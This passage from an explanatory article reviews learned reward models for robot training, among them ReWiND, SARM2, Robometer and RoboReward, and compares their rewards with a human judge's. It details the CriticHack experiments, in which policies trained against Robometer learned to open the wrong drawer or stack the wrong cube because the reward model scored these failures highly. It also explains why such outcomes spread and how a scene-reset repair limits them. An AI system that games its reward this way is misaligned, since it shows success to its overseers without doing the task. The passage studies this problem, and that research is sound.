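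They tested the models on 36 real attempts, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM sorted 35 correctly. Their version of ReWiND sorted 27 correctly, the best result among the earlier methods. ReWiND recognized all 12 successes but only seven of the failures. It gave a high score to one failed attempt in which the robot crumpled the shirt and then put it in the corner where folded shirts belonged. Without rewinding, SARM sorted only 30 attempts correctly, although its error on successful demonstrations hardly changed. This supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that rewinding mainly helps with failures.

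Chen and colleagues also used the scores to decide which parts of their demonstrations a policy should imitate most closely. When the shirt started flat, the policy succeeded in 10 of 12 trials with SARM, six with ReWiND, and one when it imitated everything equally. Using only demonstrations shorter than two minutes led to seven successes. ReWiND beat this filter only when the shirt started crumpled, with three successes to none.

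Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also keep the rewound frames in the successor, *SARM2*. They retrained ReWiND on ten real tasks and had it sort attempts at two of them. On a scale from −1 to 1, ReWiND scored 0.17 and 0.22, compared with 0.83 and 0.67 for SARM2. Liang and colleagues also use rewinding in Robometer, but combine it with recordings of real failures.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. They added ReWiND's scores to each benchmark's own sparse reward. The success rate rose from 57% to 65% on 12 Meta-World tasks, but fell from 75% to 55% on four tasks in ManiSkill, another simulator, even though ReWiND had trained on expert videos of those four tasks. Li and colleagues were testing a rival method, and may not have tuned ReWiND as carefully as its designers would have. Their robots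 also received a reward for exploring, which may be why the sparse reward worked much better here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When a robot can already find success by exploring, adding inaccurate progress scores can make it succeed less often.

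## Robometer: learning from failed attempts, and what policies exploit

ReWiND learns about failure from successful videos played backwards, although a robot in training produces plenty of real failures. These have no clear progress scores, because progress can fall as well as rise. But it is easy to compare two attempts. Dropping a cup is worse than putting it on the shelf, even if nobody can say how much of the task the robot had done when it dropped the cup.

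Robometer learns from such comparisons as well as from progress scores. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. They presented it at a robotics conference in July 2026.

### One network, three predictions

Robometer is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each cut down to eight frames so that length does not give away which is better. For every frame of the first video, it predicts the progress so far and the probability that the task is complete. It also predicts which of the two videos does the task better. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

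L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

Progress targets for demonstrations follow ReWiND's t/T rule. The success target is 0 until the last frame, where it is 1. People sometimes leave the camera running after the task is done, so Liang and colleagues sampled ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

L_preference is the same negative logarithm as in Bradley-Terry training, but Robometer predicts the preference probability with a separate output instead of calculating it from two rewards. The preferences therefore affect the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

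A failed recording without a progress score adds nothing to L_progress, but it can still be the worse video in a pair. The software builds pairs in three ways:

- It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and picks one of their instructions. The video that matches the instruction counts as better, and the other gets a progress target of 0.
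- It pairs part of a successful video with a rewound version.

Nobody had to compare videos to pair successes with failures, but the pairing depends partly on earlier human work. In RoboArena, one of the data sources, human evaluators had scored the progress of each attempt.

### What preferences and failures add

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions, in scenes that were absent from the training data. They also trained reduced versions:

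| Version | Correlation with progress in successful videos | Ranking of outcomes (Kendall's τ) | Average gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| ReWiND's architecture, same data | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means the model put about 66% of pairs in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%. The correlation with progress hardly changed. Preferences improved the ranking even without recordings of failures, when the pairs came from mismatched instructions and rewound videos.

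ReWiND's architecture did badly even with a million recordings. ReWiND had also ranked outcomes poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests when it had no demonstrations from the target setting, and this test provided none. Robometer's lead over RoboReward, the other large robot reward model, is much smaller. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size.

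They also trained policies with the reduced versions. On two simulated tasks, the policies learned fastest with the version trained on both preferences and failures.

### Practice without success reports

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy that turns random noise into movements, on a real arm. The learning algorithm left π0 unchanged and learned which noise to give it. Robometer supplied the rewards and detected when an attempt had succeeded, which a person had to do with ReWiND. With Robometer, people only had to reset the scene.

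On a one-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice with Robometer, compared with 55% with RoboReward, based on 20 trials each. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. For a two-stage task, another vision-language model split the instruction into stages, and Robometer's success predictions determined when the robot moved to the next one. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

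π0 could already do these tasks one time in five. The team behind *SOLE-R1*, a rival reward model, tried 40 tasks with policies that started from random movements and received no success signal. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced almost no successes outside Meta-World, where they passed 40% on four tasks. So far, Robometer has worked much better at improving a partly competent robot than at teaching one from nothing.

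### RoboReward against a human judge

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model's rewards can replace a person's. They trained a real robot arm on two tasks with the same learning algorithm as Liang and colleagues, and changed only the source of the reward. The human judge gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while RoboReward gave its usual score from 1 to 5.

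| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's rewards raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on the first task and 70 on the drawer task, compared with 70 and 80 for the human judge's. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the drawer task is only two trials. The robot practised each task for 6,000 steps, in attempts of at most 70 steps, so the model saved a person from judging at least 86 attempts per task. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward but not with a human judge, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap Robometer would close.

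In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that accuracy on stored recordings is a good guide to how well a model will train a robot, though later work found an important exception.

### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. The researchers trained copies of this policy with different rewards and measured the results from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

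| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The 1.6-point increase with true completion is within the margin of error. Both the right and the wrong result became more common in all five training runs that used Robometer's success probability as the reward.

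In Robometer's own recipe, the robot's reward at each step is the predicted progress minus one, and the attempt ends once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. This addresses the hovering problem in ReWiND, since a robot that waits at 0.9 progress now loses 0.1 points per step. But it does not help if Robometer mistakes the wrong drawer for the right one. In a related set of drawer attempts, its success test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes.

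The researchers then ran some of the policies on a real arm and cabinet, without further training. The starting policy opened the right drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials and the wrong one in 8.3%. After training on true completion, the figures were 20.0% and 10.0%. After training against Robometer, they were 17.5% and 24.2%. Judged by success rate alone, this was an improvement over the starting policy, but the robot now opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

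### Why accuracy checks miss the problem

A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Robometer scored 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, it scored 0.539, barely better than guessing.

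The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognize. Of the 424 failures, 352 opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer separated those from successes with a score of 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-drawer failures. The overall score is the average weighted by these numbers:

(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall score would still have been about 0.76.

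### Which outcomes become more common

Training usually raises a policy's reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the old policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In this invented example, β is 0.4:

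| Outcome | Old share | Reward | exp(reward / 0.4) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 20% | 0.8 | 7.39 | 46% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 21% |
| Neither | 65% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 33% |

The reward model correctly scores opening the right drawer above opening the wrong one, yet opening the wrong drawer becomes more common. This happens because its reward of 0.6 is well above the average of 0.38, which is low because many attempts open neither drawer. In general, when the penalty is strong enough to keep the changes small, an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average for the attempts it competes with. In the real experiment, wrong-drawer failures had an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts.

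If training optimizes the reward more strongly, the outcome with the very highest scores becomes the most common. Luo and colleagues saw this in a version of the drawer experiment where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

Sometimes an attempt competes with only some of the other attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase if the wrong cube stood in that position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes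 swapped, it fell from 18% to zero.

Across nine experiments, the rule correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true one. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training. Applying the rule requires a person or a simulator to label 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy. A person could do this from video, with far less work than judging the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

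### Putting the other drawers back

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without success labels. After each attempt, software restores the simulated scene at each of Robometer's eight frames, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, redraws the images and has Robometer score them. If the robot opened the upper drawer when the instruction did not name it, the new images show the arm moving but the drawer staying still.

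The repair lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Policies trained on the repaired reward improved by 14.1 points in simulation, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, close to the rate for policies trained on true completion.

The repair needs a simulator that stores the positions of all objects, and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It suits robots that train in simulation, but not a robot practising in a real kitchen, which has only camera images. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not work, because the starting policy also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

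Robometer's training on mismatched instructions did not prevent the problem. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the same drawer videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher (0.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (0.60). Robometer had learned to recognize the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. This is probably because videos of different tasks usually differ in many ways, so the model can tell them apart without using details such as which drawer is opened. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot does the same action to another object in the same scene.

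Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss rare, subtle or task-specific failures, and that it cannot detect a weak grip until the effects are visible. But the wrong drawer was in plain view, and the starting policy opened it in about one attempt in seven. In Liang and colleagues' own experiment with π0, the robot learned to stop moving the wrong object after training with Robometer. This is compatible with the drawer result, since training with Robometer also eliminated wrong stacks in two of the three cube arrangements Luo and colleagues tried. Whether the problem appears depends on the scene and on the mistakes the policy already makes.

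Reward models can also be too sensitive to how an instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning could flip a model's rating of the same video from failure to success. The most extensive rewording did this for about 10% of videos with RoboReward and more than half with some general-purpose models, but the study did not include Robometer.
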